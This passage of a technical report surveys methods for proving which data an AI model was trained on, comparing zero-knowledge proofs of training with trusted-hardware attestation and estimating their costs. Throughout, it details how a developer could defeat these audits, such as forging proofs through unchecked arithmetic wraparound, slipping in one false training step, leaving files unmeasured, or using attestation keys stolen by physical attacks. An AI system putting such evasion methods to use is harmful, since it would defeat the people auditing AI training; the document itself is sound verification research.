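| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024 | MobileNet v2 image classifier, 1 image | 47.5 to 328 seconds |
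| Li and Fan, 2025 | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA*, 2025 | LoRA adapters on OPT-13B, 1 text sample | 13.4 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, 2025 | LoRA adapters of rank 8 and 16, 2,048-token texts | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Sun and colleagues' network has as many weights as VGG-11, but VGG-11 needs far more multiplications because it applies each filter at many positions in an image. Kaizen's 15 minutes also include the recursion that keeps its final proof short. An early version of the Kaizen paper gave 22 minutes per step, and both figures are still cited.

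*VeriLoRA* takes about 803 seconds to produce a proof for OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights. The often-quoted figure of about 250 seconds leaves out the 554 seconds needed to commit to all the intermediate values. Both figures cover a single text, while real fine-tuning uses many texts per step. The protocol proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, but not that the batch was drawn from the dataset. Without an added proof that the records belong to the committed dataset, it would show that the update was correct for some data, but not that this was the declared data.

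*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* does include that link and reports much shorter times. The two results are hard to compare because its abstract doesn't name the base model, which strongly affects proving time. One pass over its dataset of 200,000 instruction and response pairs in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps. At the reported speeds, proving those steps would take 15 to 27 hours on one machine.

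Proving time also rises with numerical precision. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured the lower time in the table with numbers in units of 1/4,096 and the higher one with units of 1/32,768. Each doubling of the precision nearly doubled the proving time because it doubled the size of the lookup tables. The researchers estimate that an audit on rented computers can cost as little as $108 for a whole image classifier and $10 for a small recommender system.

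Training a language model from scratch is another matter. The GPT-2 run in which Choi and colleagues hid data took 18,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed of 15 minutes per step, proving that many steps one after another would take

18,000 × 15 minutes = 4,500 hours = 187.5 days

But VGG-11 has less than a tenth as many weights as that GPT-2 model, and Kaizen's steps used 16 images each, while the GPT-2 steps used about 490,000 tokens each. A proof of the actual GPT-2 run would therefore take far longer than 187.5 days. Running 100 machines in parallel would cut the 187.5 days to about two, but the total computation would stay the same.

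The ratio of proving time to training time is more useful for larger models. Garg and colleagues say that short, quickly checked proofs take at least a thousand times as long to produce as the training itself. Gensyn's OPEN-1B took 48 GPUs 27.8 days to train. At a thousandfold overhead, the same GPUs would need about 76 years to produce the proof. Replaying the run would take far less computation, so a zero-knowledge proof makes sense only if the data must stay secret or many people need to check the result.

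*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) still called it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques. The system it presents proves how well a finished model performs and does not cover training.

### What the verifier still has to trust

The verifier of a full proof doesn't have to trust the developer, but does have to accept some assumptions about the proof system. One is that certain mathematical problems are hard. The commitments in *VeriLoRA* are binding only if nobody can compute discrete logarithms in the group it uses. ZkAudit needs a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Many systems also let the developer generate the verifier's random challenges by hashing the proof so far, and the security argument for this relies on modeling the hash function's outputs as truly random.

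Some systems also need a one-time setup that produces public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those secrets could forge proofs. ZkAudit can use parameters that more than 75 parties helped generate, which are safe as long as at least one party was honest and destroyed its secret. It can also use a different type of commitment that needs no setup.

The circuit is a more likely source of error, because people write it by hand and a missing condition can make a false claim provable. *ZKBoost* describes one such fault as a risk for all systems of this kind. Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, so a number that grows too large wraps around to a small one. Suppose the prime is 101 and the circuit uses ZkAudit's rounding rule to divide 9 by 4. The correct answer, 2, satisfies 22 = 8·2 + 6. But a cheating developer could claim that the answer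 is 40 with a remainder of 5. Since 8·40 + 5 = 325, which leaves 22 when divided by 101, the equation still holds. To prevent this, the circuit has to require the answer to be at most 11, which keeps the right-hand side below 101. Real systems use primes with dozens of digits, but they need the same kind of check on every value that could wrap around. A developer who found a value without one could choose some of the weights freely, so somebody else has to audit the circuit.

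The last assumption concerns the arithmetic. Ordinary training uses floating-point numbers, but proof systems work with whole numbers, so developers usually switch to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Careless rounding can then ruin a calculation. In an example from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, two probabilities that should be 1/3 and 2/3 come out as 1/4 and 1/2 because 1.5 was rounded to 2. With care, the loss of accuracy is small. *ZKBoost*'s fixed-point trees were within 1% of the accuracy of ordinary ones, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports a rise of 2 to 3% in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

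Fixed-point arithmetic helps the verifier because every honest run gives exactly the same result. But the proof then applies only to the fixed-point model. If a developer trained a model in floating point and then repeated the run in fixed point to get a proof, the second run would end at different weights, and the proof would not match the model already in use. Unless the circuit reproduces floating-point rounding exactly, a developer has to plan for the proof before training begins.

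## Do cheaper zero-knowledge proofs still tie the model to the dataset?

A full proof of training ties a model to its dataset because the statement it proves includes the equation W = Train(D, s). If the developer swapped D for another dataset and kept the weights W, the equation would almost certainly be false. Proving this equation for a large language model takes too much computation, so researchers have designed proofs of smaller statements. The same swap can test each one. If the statement would be true whichever dataset the developer used, proving it is no evidence that the developer trained the model on D.

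### Proofs of how the finished model performs

One way to save computation is to leave out training altogether and prove only how the finished model behaves. Liang and colleagues do this in their system, zkLLMPoT. They call it a proof of training, but the procedure starts from a finished model:

1. The verifier chooses a measure, such as the model's loss, and the range of values it will accept.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
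3. The verifier chooses some texts, S, and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on those texts and proves that the committed weights give the result v.

The proved statement is

com_W = Commit(W; σ) and v = Loss(W, S)

The developer can't tune the model to the test, because it has to commit to the weights before it sees the texts. But the statement it proves doesn't include the dataset D. Suppose the averaging model has a weight of 4, and the loss is the squared distance between the record and the weight. If the verifier sends the record 5, the developer can prove a loss of 1 whether it trained the model on {3, 4, 5} or on {1, 2, 3, 10}.

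The same is true of a real model that does well on a specialised subject. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A developer could use their system to prove a loss of 0.99, but training on pirated journals might lower the loss as much as training on licensed ones. Liang and colleagues say their proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

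Leaving out training means the proof takes much less computation, since the amount doesn't depend on the number of training steps. For one text of 512 tokens on a single A100 GPU, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The verifier needs less than half a second to check the proof. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the developer does this only once. Liang and colleagues calculated the proving times by adding up separate measurements of the main operations on artificial numbers with the right dimensions, and didn't time a complete proof for a trained model. The proof also applies to a copy of the weights that the developer has converted to whole numbers, so somebody still has to check that this copy corresponds to the model in use.

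A proof of this kind could still help expose undeclared data. Suppose a publisher has planted a random nine-digit number in an article, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The publisher could send the developer the real number and 999 random alternatives, and ask for a proof of the model's loss on each. If the model never trained on the number, the chance that the real one would have the lowest loss is at most 1 in 1,000. At 41 to 59 seconds per text, the proofs would take 11 to 16 hours. The publisher wouldn't need to see the weights or trust the developer's figures. If the real number had the lowest loss and the article wasn't in the committed dataset, that would be good evidence that the developer trained on undeclared data.

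### A signed dataset and a weight change

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to prove that an answer came from a model trained on an authorised dataset. Their example is a hospital that lets a company fine-tune a language model on its patient records. The hospital builds a hash tree over the records and signs its root along with a description of the dataset. The company fine-tunes a base model with weights W₀ and gets weights W. When a user asks a question, the company returns the answer with a proof of five facts, which in simplified form are:

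```
1. The hospital's signature on the root and description is valid.
2. ΔW = W − W₀
3. v = Hash(random values from the company's own commitments)
4. B = ΔW · v
5. t = Hash(commitment to the root and description, question, answer)
```

ΔW is the list of changes that fine-tuning made to a layer's weights, and v is an equally long list of numbers. The company multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get B, which it also commits to. The proof covers facts 2 to 4 for every layer.

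The dataset's root appears in this statement, but no equation connects the records to the weights. Suppose the base model has a weight of 0, the hospital has signed the dataset {1, 2, 3}, and the hash gives v = 7. A company that trains the averaging model on those three records gets a weight of 2, so B is 14. If it also trains on an undeclared 10, the weight is 4 and B is 28. If it ignores the hospital's data and sets the weight to 50, B is 350. The proof is valid in all three cases because B is whatever the multiplication gives, and nobody compares it with a value calculated from the records.

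The link between dataset and model is therefore weak. The company derives v from the random values it used to commit to the hospital's signature and description. To produce a proof, it must have a valid signature for some dataset and commit to some weight change. The proof doesn't show that the dataset caused the weight change. It doesn't even show that the answer came from the committed model, since the last hash covers the question and answer but not the weights.

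Namazi and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a valid proof gives a statistical guarantee that the claimed dataset helped to produce the weights. They also describe an attacker who trains on unauthorised data while claiming to have used authorised data. But in their formal definition of soundness, an attacker succeeds only by getting a proof accepted for a description that the authority never signed. A company that holds a genuine signature and trains on something else falls outside that definition, so their security theorem doesn't rule this attack out.

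The system is fast because it doesn't prove any training. On a laptop, Namazi and colleagues measured 0.84 seconds to produce a proof for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32, although their comparison with other systems lists 122 seconds. They suggest combining it with Kaizen, which proves every training step, and with another system that proves how the model produced its answer. That would make sense, because a full proof of training doesn't show where the committed records came from, and the hospital's signature is evidence of that. But the developer would then have to compute the full proof as well.

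### Proving a random sample of steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the training data in the statement and save computation by proving only some of the steps. Their design is for the pre-training of very large models, and nobody has built it yet. It would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes the hash that covers the procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. The verifier commits to a secret seed that will later select the steps to check.
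2. The verifier picks random records from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step from the initial weights and proves that it did so correctly. This shows that the developer can run the committed procedure on the committed data.
3. During training, the developer publishes Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. It also commits to the weights and links each step's hashes to those of the step before. Meanwhile, a recorder outside the developer's control hashes the traffic between the machines.
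4. After training, the verifier signs the end of this chain and only then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
5. The developer repeats the selected steps and proves that the results are correct and match both its own hashes and the recorder's.

For a selected step i, the developer has to prove that

```
the batch dᵢ follows from the seed and has Merkle paths to the dataset's root
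Wᵢ = Step(Wᵢ₋₁, dᵢ)
the messages between machines match the recorder's hashes
```

If the developer used a different batch, at least one of these lines should fail. The two cheaper systems lack this check. The verifier also never sees the data, the weights or the model's architecture, whereas a verifier who checks a run by retraining needs all three.

Including the dataset in the statement also lets the developer prove facts about its contents. Before training, the developer could promise that a public classifier would flag no more than a certain share of the records as, for instance, dangerous biology. The developer could then run the classifier inside the proof on records that the verifier selects at random. The verifier would learn approximately what share is flagged without reading any records.

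### Checking one step of a large model

Even one step of a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, involves too much arithmetic to prove in full. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ equations. They therefore sample within the step as well. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a separate sum of products. The verifier selects 4,605 entries at random from each large result, and the developer proves that those are correct. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance that all the selected ones were right would be

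0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

With this sampling, a step takes about 2.6 × 10¹³ equations. An extra training record usually changes almost every entry of a weight update, so if a developer calculated the update from the wrong data, far more than 1% of its entries would be wrong.

The design also works directly with floating-point numbers, whereas most proof systems require a switch to fixed-point. The proof splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, then checks that the result, including the rounding, is what the GPU should have produced. The developer could therefore prove the run that made the model, without repeating it in another number format.

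This only works if a repeated step gives exactly the same numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much deterministic settings slow training, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. The slowdown was 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Gensyn reported a much larger slowdown for OPEN-1B, but its software gives identical results on different types of hardware, while these settings only have to do so on the same type.

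### Why the design needs an independent recorder

The developer produces all the hashes in the chain, so the chain alone doesn't show what the cluster was doing. In the one-weight model that moves halfway towards each batch's average, the declared batches (4, 8) and (3, 7) take the weight from 0 to 3 and then to 4. Suppose the cluster also trains on the undeclared batch (9, 11), which takes the weight to 7. The developer could run the training on only the declared batches on other machines and publish only the hashes from that run. Every step would pass because the declared batches do take the weight from 0 to 3 to 4. Users would get the model with the weight of 7, and if they could only reach it through an interface, they wouldn't see that its weight isn't 4.

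A recorder on the cluster would expose this. Machines training a large model must exchange data at every step, so the recorder would capture traffic from three steps, while the developer's chain had only two. Comparing the two counts wouldn't require a proof.

The recorder also supplies evidence about what happened within a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer model that has one layer on each of two machines. In each step, the first machine sends its layer's outputs to the second, and the second sends gradients back. The recorder builds a Merkle tree over each message. If the verifier selects that step, the developer must open one of the outputs under the developer's published root, then open the number at that output's position in the message under the recorder's root. The proof fails if the two numbers differ.

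The proposed recorder could be a passive device that the verifier owns and that copies the traffic on the cables. The verifier would then need to trust only a physical object it controls. Alternatively, the developer could use network cards that sign a statement of what firmware they are running. These cards are easier to install in an existing cluster, but a developer who can tamper with the firmware or the supply chain could defeat them.

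Neither kind is ready. The passive device would have to hash at least 400 gigabits of traffic per second, and it doesn't yet exist as open hardware that a verifier could inspect. Someone also has to work out which bytes on the cable belong to which number in the model. Nvidia's communication software arranges the bytes differently depending on its settings, and the layout isn't a stable public format.

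### The chance of catching undeclared data

Suppose the developer trains on α times as much data as it declared. A fraction 1/α of the data is then declared, and the remaining 1 − 1/α has no Merkle path to the published root. If the verifier asks the developer to open Q randomly chosen inputs from the run, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1/α)^Q

If the developer used ten times the declared data, 90% of the inputs would fail, and two checks would miss them all with a chance of only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Smaller additions need many more checks:

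| Total data used | Undeclared share | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the declared amount | 90% | 2 |
| 2 times | 50% | 7 |
| 1.1 times | 9% | 49 |
| 1.01 times | 1% | 463 |

The last row follows from the same formula, though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues stop at 1.1. In the GPT-2 experiment by Choi and colleagues, the smallest addition was 5% of one segment out of 18, or about 0.3% of the whole run. Finding it with 99% probability would take about 1,660 checks, or about 9% of the run's 18,000 steps. Retraining 11% of the run in whole segments would find it only 11% of the time. Checking random steps works better because they are spread over the whole run, which gives the verifier many chances to hit an affected step.

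The formula assumes that the developer's software publishes hashes of the data it really used. A cheating developer could publish the hash of the declared batch and train on another one. Opening the input would then reveal nothing, and the developer would have to be caught by a proof of the computation. Such a proof is much more expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs for Llama 3.1 405B on 1,024 GPUs:

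| What the developer proves | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A complete step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

At those prices, 463 complete steps would cost about $6.5 million. The estimates depend on an assumed proving speed that the researchers haven't yet measured for this kind of arithmetic.

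A similar calculation covers any kind of cheating that affects many steps. If 1% of the steps are false and the verifier checks 1,000 of them, the chance of missing every false step is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

This assumes that checking a false step always exposes it, which in practice requires a proof of nearly the whole step. A thousand such proofs would cost $14 million, or 14% of a $100 million training budget. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a cheaper plan, at about $326,000 or 0.33% of the budget, that mostly checks single operations and layers and proves only ten complete steps. Those ten proofs would catch a run with 1% false steps only about 10% of the time. The smaller checks would improve the odds, but a developer could keep nearly all the operations in a step consistent and hide the false one among more than 2,000 matrix multiplications.

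### One false step may be enough

If only one step in the run is false, the chance of selecting it is 1,000/T, where T is the total number of steps. For a run of 100,000 steps, that is 1%. A single false step can change a large model completely, even though one batch usually has little effect, because only the equation Wᵢ = Step(Wᵢ₋₁, dᵢ) connects the weights before a step to the weights after it. If nobody checks the equation for one step, the developer can present any weights as that step's output.

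For example, the developer could train a secret model on undeclared data, on a separate cluster without a recorder. On the recorded cluster, it could follow the declared procedure for the first half of the run, load the secret model's weights from a disk, and then resume the declared procedure until the end. Only one step in the chain would be false, yet much of what the final model learned could come from undeclared data. The recorder might not detect this, because all the traffic between the machines could come from ordinary training steps.

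A verifier could make this harder by asking for a proof of how far the weights moved in every step. Choi and colleagues catch sudden jumps similarly, by comparing neighbouring checkpoints. The developer could then spread the jump over many steps, but a randomly selected step would be more likely to be false.

The complete solution is to prove every step and combine the proofs, as Kaizen does. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention this as a possible upgrade. But even with sampling inside each step, 100,000 proofs at $14,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times as much as the training.

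Hardware errors can also make an honest developer fail a check. Processors occasionally miscalculate without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have roughly 100 to 1,000 of them. If each fell in a different step of a 100,000-step run, a sample of 1,000 steps would contain one to ten on average. When an honest developer repeated one of those steps, the results wouldn't match the published hashes. The verifier therefore can't treat every mismatch as proof of cheating, and a dishonest developer could blame a false step on the hardware. A miscalculated number looks very different from a complete replacement of the weights, but smaller changes would be harder to distinguish from hardware errors, and nobody has yet developed a reliable test.

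### What the developer would have to do, and what is still missing

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would make training 2 to 10% more expensive, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of this is the cost of deterministic training, which they measured, though on a model less than a fiftieth of the size. The cost of hashing the intermediate values, 0.5 to 1.5%, is an estimate for software that they haven't finished optimising. The total also leaves out a slowdown when single layers are split across the GPUs in one machine, as developers of the largest models commonly do. The deterministic settings they tested reduced communication speed between those GPUs by 64 to 89% for large messages. They expect custom software to solve this.

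The developer would also have to keep enough information to reproduce any step the verifier might select. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so storing the weights after all 100,000 steps would take about 81 petabytes. The developer could save occasional checkpoints and replay the run from there, or the verifier could check each part of the run before the developer deletes its data. If the developer can't reproduce a selected step, the verifier has to count it as a failure. Otherwise, the developer could claim to have lost the data for any step it didn't want to prove.

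The forecast of a working prototype in 36 months, around mid-2029, depends on progress on several unsolved problems at once. The riskiest is proving the backward pass. Earlier systems have done this for small networks and for LoRA fine-tuning, but nobody has done it for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they will have to redesign the protocol if this is impossible.

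Even a working version of the basic design would leave several cases uncovered:

- **Mixture-of-experts models:** these models send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, and the choice depends on the data. The developer would have to commit to those choices and prove them too. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are both models of this type.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model generates its own training data, so the developer can't commit to all of it in advance.
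- **Traffic inside a machine:** the recorder is attached to the network between machines and can't observe what the GPUs in one machine send each other.
- **Training at several sites:** different organisations may control different parts of the network, and the design assumes that the verifier can observe every link between machines.
- **The initial weights:** the commitment fixes them, but the basic design doesn't prove that they came from a random draw.

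The design also assumes that the developer hasn't compromised the recorder. The recorder computes its hashes with a key kept secret from the verifier, so that the verifier can't guess the contents of the traffic. If the developer could bribe the recorder's operator, replace the recorder's firmware or get the key, it could produce valid hashes for traffic that never crossed the network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping the key inside a trusted execution environment, but the verifier would then have to trust the company that made the chip.

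## Can trusted hardware vouch for the data a model was trained on?

If the whole training run takes place inside a trusted execution environment, the processor can sign a statement of which data went in and which weights came out. Nobody has to repeat the training or prove it mathematically, so the extra computation is small. But the verifier has to trust the company that made the processor and assume that the developer can't obtain the signing key.

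### How a processor attests a training run

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, built a system that attests training runs on Intel processors. It uses Intel's SGX technology, in which the trusted execution environment is a protected area of memory called an enclave. A run has five stages:

1. The processor loads the training program into the enclave and hashes it. The hash covers the training script, the PyTorch library and the other program files.
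2. The data loader, which is part of this program, copies the dataset into the enclave and hashes each file as it reads it.
3. The program trains the model inside the enclave.
4. The program hashes the finished weights.
5. The hardware signs all the hashes with an attestation key, which Intel has certified.

In simplified form, the signed statement is

Sign( h(program), h(D), h(architecture), h(settings), h(W) )

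where h is a hash function, D is the dataset and W is the finished weights. The verifier checks that Intel certified the key, that the program is one that somebody has reviewed, and that h(D) matches the dataset commitment. For this last check, the loader has to hash the data in the same way as the commitment does, including any random value that the developer mixed in.

For the one-weight model that moves halfway towards each batch's average, an honest run on the batches (4, 8) and (3, 7) produces a statement with the hash of those four records and the hash of the final weight, 4. If the developer adds a file containing 9 and 11 to the training folder, the loader hashes that file too, and h(D) no longer matches the commitment. Rounding errors don't matter here, because nobody compares two runs.

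The loader has to hash the same copy of the data that the program trains on. The developer controls the disk and the operating system, so if the program hashed a file and then opened it again for training, the developer could supply a clean file the first time and a different one the second. Duddu and colleagues prevent this by reading each file into the enclave once and using that copy for both hashing and training.

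Duddu and colleagues trained six models with between 12,290 and 14.7 million weights. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time, and 0.01% or less for the four larger models. The largest model took almost 11 hours to train, and hashing and signing took 1.4 seconds. The baseline was the same training already inside an enclave, so these percentages exclude any slowdown from the enclave itself. The experiments also used an ordinary processor, whereas large models need GPUs.

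### Why attesting the code at start-up is not enough

Many systems attest only what is in memory when a program starts, which may be enough for a customer checking that a rented server is running the right software. But a training program usually opens its dataset after it has started, so the hash taken at start-up is the same whether the developer gives it licensed text or pirated novels.

In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without showing each other their data. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) argue in *EXCLAVEFL* that attestations for this kind of training must cover what happens to the data while the program runs, because an auditor who had only the start-up attestations would have to rerun the whole job to find out whether it produced the final model.

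In their system, the protected program produces a signed record after each operation, such as cleaning a dataset, training for one round or averaging the organisations' results. Each record contains a hash of the inputs, the code and the outputs. The auditor links the records where one's output matches another's input. If someone changed the data between two operations, the hashes don't match. If someone skipped the cleaning, the training record links directly to the uncleaned dataset.

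For the one-weight model, the records of an honest run would be:

```
Step 1:  weight 0, batch (4, 8)  →  weight 3
Step 2:  weight 3, batch (3, 7)  →  weight 4
```

Suppose the developer takes the weight of 3 out of the protected area, trains it on the undeclared batch (9, 11), which changes it to 6.5, and puts it back. The second step then starts from 6.5, but no record has 6.5 as its output. Liu and Sharma's training log exposes a gap in the same way, but the developer controls the software that produces the log.

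The system also links each training step to a dataset commitment. Each organisation stores its data on a disk image with a Merkle tree, and the protected machine checks every block against the tree as the program reads it. The record of the training step includes the Merkle root combined with a random value. An auditor can follow the dataset through the whole run using only hashes. For simulated records from 100 organisations and 1,000 rounds, checking the signatures and linking the records took 19 seconds.

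Records made during the run should also work for reinforcement learning, because the program could sign the hash of each batch of generated answers together with the hash of the weights that produced it. Guo and colleagues tested ordinary training on text and images, but not reinforcement learning.

### What has to be inside the measured boundary

An attestation supports the words "and nothing else" only if the record includes everything that can influence the weights. If one input escapes measurement, the developer can use it to bring in undeclared data. The two-batch model, which should end at 4, shows what can happen:

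| What escapes measurement | What the developer does | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| The initial weights | Starts from 8 instead of 0 | 6 |
| A second data file | Trains on (9, 11) after the declared batches | 7 |
| Another machine | Mixes its average of 10 into the second batch | 5.25 |
| The final weights | Attaches the attestation to another model | Any value |

In every case, the statement would still contain the correct hashes of the program and the four declared records.

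A second data file can easily be left out of h(D). Duddu and colleagues run ordinary software in an enclave using a tool called Gramine, which lets the developer list files as "trusted" or "allowed". Gramine checks trusted files against a hash but lets the program open allowed files without a check. If the program read an allowed file without going through the hashing loader, the file's contents would not affect h(D). The processor's measurement includes the list of files, so the developer can't change it secretly, but somebody still has to read the list and notice the problem.

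The same person has to read the training program, since its hash doesn't show whether the code contains hidden documents or opens a network connection. Duddu and colleagues suggest that an independent endorser certify which programs may make which claims. They also point out that an attestation doesn't show that the program is correct. For example, it can confirm that a developer used a certain privacy method, but not that the code implements it properly.

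A verifier also needs to know where the initial weights came from. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework from Intel Labs, chains attestations together for this purpose. Each attestation includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a fine-tuned model back to its base model and from there to earlier datasets. But the chain ends at the first model that has no attestation.

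All accelerators and the connections between them must also be inside the boundary. A single unprotected GPU could introduce the effects of undeclared records through its gradients, as in the third row of the table. With Nvidia's confidential computing technology, the verifier receives an attestation from each GPU as well as from the main processor. The hardware encrypts the traffic between them, with a check that exposes any changes made in transit.

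### The model that people use

An attestation covers only the weights whose hash it contains, so a compressed or further trained model needs another attestation that starts from the old one.

An attestation also doesn't show that the developer did nothing else. Guo and colleagues describe each of their records as proof that the stated code turned the stated inputs into the stated outputs at least once. The developer could still have trained a second model on other machines.

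The developer can also run the finished model in an enclave to connect the attested run to the service. Laminator can sign each answer together with the hashes of the question and the model, and a user can compare the model's hash with the one in the training attestation. Signing every answer with the hardware took 23 to 32 milliseconds, which for the smallest model was about 40 times as long as producing the answer. Duddu and colleagues reduced the signing time to less than 5 milliseconds by having the enclave create its own key, which the hardware attests once and the enclave then uses to sign the answers.

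### The cost on GPUs

Most published figures for confidential computing on GPUs are for inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions. They are a poor guide to training, which usually requires much more communication between GPUs.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much the protection slows inference and training on one machine with eight Blackwell-generation B200 GPUs. They ran each job with the protection on and off and changed nothing else. Inference was only about 1 to 3% slower with well-configured software, but 30 to 40% slower with poor configurations. Training was 10 to 13% slower in the common bfloat16 format and 24% slower in a more compact 8-bit format. The GPUs calculated as fast as before, and all the delay in training came from encrypting their communication.

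Earlier results for the previous generation, Hopper, look far worse. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied a common method in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model and the GPUs combine their gradients at every step. With four H100s, training took on average 8.68 times as long. For n GPUs and k exchanges per step, the number of encryption and authentication operations is

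4 × k × (n − 1)

GPT-2 XL, the largest model they tested, required 142 exchanges per step, which comes to 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Training took 41.6 times as long, but combining small messages into larger ones reduced this to about three times.

| Study | Hardware | Training job | Training time compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4 H100s, simulated encryption | Average of six models, default settings | 8.68 times |
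| Lee and colleagues | 4 H100s, simulated encryption | GPT-2 XL, larger messages | 3.03 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41 billion weights, bfloat16 | 1.13 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 1.24 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Mixture-of-experts, about 43 billion weights | 1.11 times |

The Blackwell figures are better evidence of the slowdown a developer would see today, because Asad and Grunseid measured real encrypted links between GPUs. Nvidia hadn't released the drivers for protected training across several Hopper GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption software to imitate it. Their imitation came close to the real system on a single GPU, but they couldn't compare it with real encrypted links. They also trained GPT-2 XL on only one text per GPU at a time, which left little computation to offset the communication. Asad and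 Grunseid, however, work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they didn't test whether the protection was secure or measure how long attestation takes.

Attestation itself should add little time to training. Guo and colleagues needed 687 milliseconds to hash a gigabyte of data and about 4 milliseconds to sign a record. At that speed, hashing the 400 billion tokens used to train Gensyn's OPEN-1B would take about 18 minutes, assuming four bytes per token, compared with 27.8 days for the training run. Their complete system slowed training by less than 12%, including in an experiment where four organisations each trained GPT-2 on one protected H100.

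The main uncertainty is how protected training performs across more than one machine. Spoczynski and colleagues reported a slowdown of less than 8% for small fine-tuning jobs, but they left training across several protected machines to future work, which would require the machines to attest to one another and keep their records consistent. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure it either, but they explain that turning on the protection blocks the fast route GPUs in different machines normally use to exchange data, so the data have to pass through the main processors at both ends. A new hardware standard may eventually restore the fast route. Until somebody measures a protected cluster, the 10 to 13% figure applies only to eight GPUs in one machine, and the Llama-sized run that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues used for their estimates would need 128 such machines.

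### Whom the verifier has to trust

Attestation requires the verifier to trust the chip vendor. Intel, AMD and Nvidia certify the attestation keys for their own products. A vendor that certified a false key, whether by choice or under pressure from a government, could make a fabricated attestation look genuine. The vendors also write the firmware that controls the protected area, and much of it is proprietary. Guo and colleagues couldn't modify AMD's firmware for their experiments, so they used a software substitute that they describe as slightly less secure.

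Attestation keys can also be stolen. Intel's SGX stores its attestation key in protected memory, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to read secrets from such memory indirectly, for instance by observing how a program uses the processor's caches. This is usually a privacy problem, but if the secret is an attestation key, the attacker can use it to sign false statements. AMD keeps its main attestation key in a separate security processor, but that key often certifies other keys that are stored in protected memory. An attacker who steals one of those can impersonate the attested program.

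Guo and colleagues propose an "exclave" to deal with this. It keeps no secrets in the program's memory. The security processor holds the only key and signs each record directly, so the machine's owner couldn't forge a record even after reading everything in the protected area. But the design still depends on the owner being unable to alter the memory, and it doesn't cover advanced physical attacks such as extracting the key from the security processor.

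Excluding physical attacks makes sense for the usual customers of this technology, who rent computers from a cloud company and want to keep their data private. The cloud company has physical access, but it has a reputation to protect and little to gain from opening a customer's server. But when the claim is about training data, the developer is the party under suspicion, and a developer with its own data centre can open its servers whenever it likes.

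### Physical attacks on attestation

According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, trusted hardware is meant to give users privacy, integrity and correct computation on servers they don't control. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed the TEE.fail attack, which broke these protections on recent Intel and AMD servers. The attack is neither difficult nor expensive. SecurityWeek reports that it requires physical access to the machine, and The Hacker News (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. In some cases, the researchers obtained attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. They could also use stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's GPU attestation and run AI workloads without any protection.

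Two other attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier. Both required physical access to servers with an older type of memory. WireTap extracted an attestation key from an Intel SGX machine. Battering RAM defeated the memory protection of Intel SGX and AMD's equivalent, so an attacker could get at data that the hardware was supposed to keep isolated.

For a dataset commitment, a stolen attestation key is the most serious problem, because the developer no longer has to run the attested program. It could train the one-weight model on (4, 8), (3, 7) and the undeclared (9, 11), ending with a weight of 7, then sign a statement that lists only the first four records beside the hash of 7. The signature would be genuine, so the verifier couldn't detect the fraud by examining it. A vendor can revoke a key it knows is stolen, but a developer who took the key from its own server has no reason to report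 the theft.

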